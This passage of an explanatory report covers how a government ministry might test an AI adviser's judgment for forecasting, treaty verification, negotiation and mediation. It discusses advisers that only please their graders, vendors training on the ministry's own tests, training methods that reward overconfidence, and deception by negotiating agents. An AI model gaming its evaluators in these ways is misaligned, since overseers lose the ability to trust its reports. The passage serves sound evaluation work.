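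An adviser that has copied the analysts' view of the world could pass half of these tests. Its answers would be consistent with each other, stay the same when the wording changes, and please a panel of similar specialists. The ministry should therefore give most weight to scored forecasts and to cases where the right answer differs from what the analysts expect.

### Combining the results

Suppose the adviser passes a consistency check and a framing test, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and then beats the analysts on scored forecasts, with a ratio of 4. If the ministry started at even odds and the tests are independent, it can multiply the ratios:

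1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 = 9

The odds that the adviser is sound are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Independent here means that among sound systems, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing another, and the same is true among hollow ones.

These ratios are invented, and the studies behind the individual tests don't provide real ones for the whole set. Estimating the real ratios would require counting how many systems with real judgment, and how many that only please their graders, pass each combination of tests.

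The consistency check and the framing test are probably not independent. An adviser that always answers 50% passes most consistency checks and also ignores every change of wording, so the second pass may add little to the first. Suppose 90% of sound systems and 60% of hollow ones pass each test. The table shows how the final odds depend on the overlap:

| Overlap between the two tests | Sound systems that pass both | Hollow systems that pass both | Ratio for both passes | Final odds |
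|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 36% | 2.25 | 9 to 1 |
| Partial | 85.5% | 48% | 1.8 | 7 to 1 |
| Complete | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 |

When the odds that the adviser has real judgment drop from 9:1 to 6:1, the probability that it does falls from 90% to 86%. The chance that it only pleases its graders rises from 10% to 14%, making it about 1.4 times as high.

The starting odds matter more than the overlap between tests. A ministry that thought only one adviser in five was sound would end at 2.25 to 1, or 69%, even if the tests were independent. The ministry must also count failures. If the adviser had failed the consistency check, with a ratio of 0.25, and passed the other two tests, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1, starting from even odds. The calculation is worthless if a vendor reports three passes and leaves out three failures.

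### When a test becomes a training target

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using consistency to train AI systems as well as to test them. During training, a developer would penalise the system by the amount a bettor could be certain of winning by exploiting its contradictions. Calculating this penalty requires no outcomes or human ratings, so the developer can repeat the process as often as its computing budget allows. Andrews also suggests having a second model write new problems based on earlier results, and counting contradictions between the system's answers to different wordings of the same problem.

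A vendor that followed this proposal would be training its adviser on the ministry's consistency check and on part of its framing test. If 99% of sound systems and 97% of hollow ones then passed each test, both ratios would fall from 1.5 to about 1.02. The same three passes would give the ministry odds of about 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, even though the adviser's results looked better. The training would still be reasonable, because contradictory advice is hard to use. But Andrews acknowledges that a perfectly consistent system can have arbitrary beliefs and aims, and in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a penalty for contradictions did not improve accuracy.

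Fresh questions protect against a system that has memorised the old ones, but they don't help much here, because the adviser has learned to be consistent in general and will be consistent on new questions too. To detect that, the ministry needs a kind of test that the vendor doesn't know the adviser will face.

Andrews describes one candidate, which checks spending choices instead of probabilities. Suppose a site inspection costs 3 units, a satellite picture costs 1, and the adviser has a budget of 12. It buys two inspections and six pictures, although it could have bought three of each. The price of an inspection then rises to 4 and the budget to 15. The adviser now buys three of each, although it could have bought its first choice again for 14. If more inspections and more pictures are always better, no stable set of priorities explains both choices. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites,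 GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on this kind of consistency, but the study used only two goods and few budgets, so a ministry should use more of both in its own test.

A withheld test loses its value as the vendor learns about it. The ministry should tell the vendor whether the adviser passed but not which questions it got wrong. It should also ask which kinds of test the vendor used in training.

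### Training on real outcomes

Developers can avoid relying on the tastes of human graders by rewarding a system for the accuracy of its forecasts, measured by Brier score once the outcome is known. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. It then forecast better than a related model seven times its size.

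Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web during training, so the reward also shaped how it gathered evidence. Training on Polymarket questions cut its searches per forecast from 3.8 to 2.25 and improved its calibration by 30–40%. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, against 0.256 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Under the assumptions behind the earlier sample-size figures, a test that small could not reliably detect a difference below about 0.026, so this was a tie. That is still a good result, because the trained model cost only about 5% as much to run.

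Training on outcomes can go wrong in less obvious ways. *AlphaBet* (2026) cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that GRPO, a common training method, can make forecasters overconfident. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A simplified case with two answers shows the problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model forecasts 70% once and 90% once:

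| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the 90% forecast, plain Brier score | +0.08 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Reward for the 90% forecast after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The exaggerated forecast does worse on average under the plain score, as it should. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a small gain the same weight as a large loss, so training favours the exaggeration.

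The order of the training questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then trains on a question about who will win the primaries.

A single outcome is also a noisy measure of judgment, since a lucky guess scores as well as a well-reasoned forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* therefore rewards the forecasting process, using a five-part rubric that ignores the outcome. This again gives the system a grader it could learn to please. But the resulting model ranked second on both measures of FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark, so the rubric seems to have rewarded something useful. Buyers should still ask how the system's forecasts compared with what happened.

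The larger limit is the time it takes for outcomes to arrive. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training system that generates about 2,000 questions a day and updates the model as the answers come in. Such a system learns fastest from questions that are resolved soon, and it can't yet learn from whether a treaty survives until 2035. The vendor also can't use outcomes to train the adviser's written reasons or recommendations, so it would probably still use analysts' ratings for those.

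### From forecasting to bargaining and verification

Ministries also want help negotiating treaties and checking that states obey them. A good forecasting record is weak evidence of skill at either. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on current benchmarks carries over even to forecasting in general. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that M6, a financial forecasting competition, showed a difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions.

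In bargaining, the other side reacts to each offer and hides what it would accept. AI agents can bargain well in some settings. In *PieArena*, Zhu and Cui (2026) tested agents on exercises from business-school negotiation courses, and a leading agent matched or beat trained students. They also measured deception and reputation separately from the deals reached, which matters to a ministry that will face the same governments again next year.

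The number of deals an agent closes can be very misleading. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents bargained over supply contracts with private information:

| | AI agents | Ideally rational bargainers |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds needed | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible value gained, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share gained after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

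A buyer who looked only at closed deals would miss the loss of about a third of the value. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) likewise found failures in price negotiations that did not show up in outcome-only scores, but it has not yet tested negotiations over several issues, which treaty talks usually involve.

Verification is a different task again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for all large-scale computing and checking that each use complies with the agreement. An inspector therefore needs evidence about particular machines, not just an estimate that a breach is 30% likely. The ministry could test the adviser for this job by hiding false entries in practice accounts, then counting how many the adviser catches and how many false alarms it raises.

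False alarms matter because breaches are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 declared uses break the rules, and the adviser catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest uses. It will flag four or five real breaches and about 20 honest uses, so fewer than one flag in five is right. That is useful for deciding where to send inspectors but far too weak for an accusation. According to the same paper, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance in nuclear inspections and mostly leaves enforcement to states. A ministry could divide the work similarly between its adviser and its officials.

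### Mediation and the Habermas Machine

A mediator's job is to bring people to agreement, so their approval may seem like a good measure of its work. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), they describe testing it on groups of about five people, with questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.

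Each participant privately writes an opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements, a second predicts how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election picks the winner. The participants then write critiques, and the system revises the statement. The researchers trained the second model on participants' rankings, so approval was the training target.

They measured more than approval, however:

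| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants' choice between AI and human statements | They preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Ratings by 155 outsiders | The AI's were clearer and more informative, with no clear difference in fairness or in covering the minority view |
| Participants' positions before and after | Agreement within groups rose by about 8 points |
| Weight of minority opinions in the text | 0.29 at first, equal to the minority's average share, and 0.36 after critiques |

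The 56% is the weakest evidence of good mediation, because the developers had trained the system to win that kind of vote and it competed against participants with brief training, not professionals. The shift in positions is stronger evidence, because the system was not trained to produce it and no such shift occurred in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. But the human mediators' statements seemed to have a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the procedure may explain part of the shift. People can also agree on something false, and the Habermas Machine did not check facts.

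Later work has mostly questioned what approval proves. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the result "underdetermined", because participants may have reasoned their way to common ground or the system may only have found wording that nobody minded. Flechtner would measure whether people develop a shared understanding of how their reasons lead to their preferences, even if they still disagree. In 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, the discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but this shared understanding improved only about 30% as much as in human assemblies. Because no people took part in those runs, the finding is only indirect evidence about a system that mediates between people.

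In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) found that AI groups reached full agreement far more often than the human groups they imitated, and that their agreement did not track accuracy. A ministry that rehearses a negotiation with AI delegates should therefore not take their agreement as a forecast of the real negotiation.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising thousands of opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority views, which the Habermas Machine did not do in its small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who helped develop the machine, warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that seeking approval from large groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest a human facilitator could use the machine's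 statements as drafts.

In a newer experiment, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played a seller in a dispute with an AI buyer. They had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The sellers' negative emotion fell after the AI mediator's messages but not clearly after the human's. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with the human and 54% with no mediator, differences that chance could easily explain (p = 0.53). Another AI model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's on anger and hardly at all on fear.

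Bland wording is especially dangerous in a treaty. Every delegation might approve a promise to keep computing power "at responsible levels", but no inspector could apply it. The ministry can test a draft by describing ten imaginary cases and asking each delegation separately which ones comply. If the delegations all approve the sentence but classify the cases differently, the mediator hasn't settled the dispute.

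### Matching the use to the evidence

How much evidence the ministry needs depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Let *L* be the loss from trusting a hollow adviser, *B* the benefit it gives up by refusing a sound one, and *p* the probability that the adviser is sound. Trusting the adviser is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *B*

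The left side is the odds from the combined tests. With invented losses, the rule gives these answers for three uses of the compute-cap adviser:

| Use | Loss relative to benefit | Allowed at 9 to 1? | Allowed at 6 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion beside an analyst's | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting routine declarations, with human review | 8 | Yes | No |
| Accusing a state without review | 100 | No | No |

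Whether the ministry delegates the sorting therefore depends on how far it thinks the two tests overlap. Refusing to delegate can also do harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees the breaches that an unused adviser would have caught. If the analysts are overworked and miss many warnings, *B* is large and weaker evidence is enough.

A second opinion is safe only if analysts can reject it when it is wrong. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback did not learn to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. Analysts should therefore write down their own estimates before they see the adviser's. The ministry should keep both sets of estimates and score them later.

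When the adviser sorts declarations, officials should review a random sample that includes the ones it found harmless, since any breaches it missed will be among them. If it gets 5% of cases wrong, a sample of 60 will very probably include at least one mistake. The ministry should also decide what to delegate subject by subject, because a good record on one may not carry over to another.

Acting on forecasts makes them harder to score. If the adviser gives a 60% chance of a breach, and the ministry's warning persuades the state to stay under the cap, a useful forecast will look like a poor one. Xu and colleagues list this feedback as an unsolved problem in forecasting research. The ministry can reduce it by sealing some forecasts until the outcome is known, on questions where it would not have acted anyway.

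Each update to the model weakens the earlier evidence. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update changed how the model responded to users within days. Suppose the ministry is 90% sure that the old version is sound, but thinks there is a 20% chance that an update has changed the adviser so much that it is only 50% likely to be sound. The ministry's confidence falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, or odds of about 4.6 to 1. By the rule above, officials can keep using the adviser for second opinions but should stop delegating the sorting to it until they have retested it.

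They can rerun the consistency checks, the paired cases and a withheld test within a day. New forecasts will take months to settle, so the contract should require the vendor to announce every update, including changes to the model's standing instructions, and to keep the old version running for a while. The ministry can then ask both versions the same open questions and have analysts examine those where the two versions' answers differ most.
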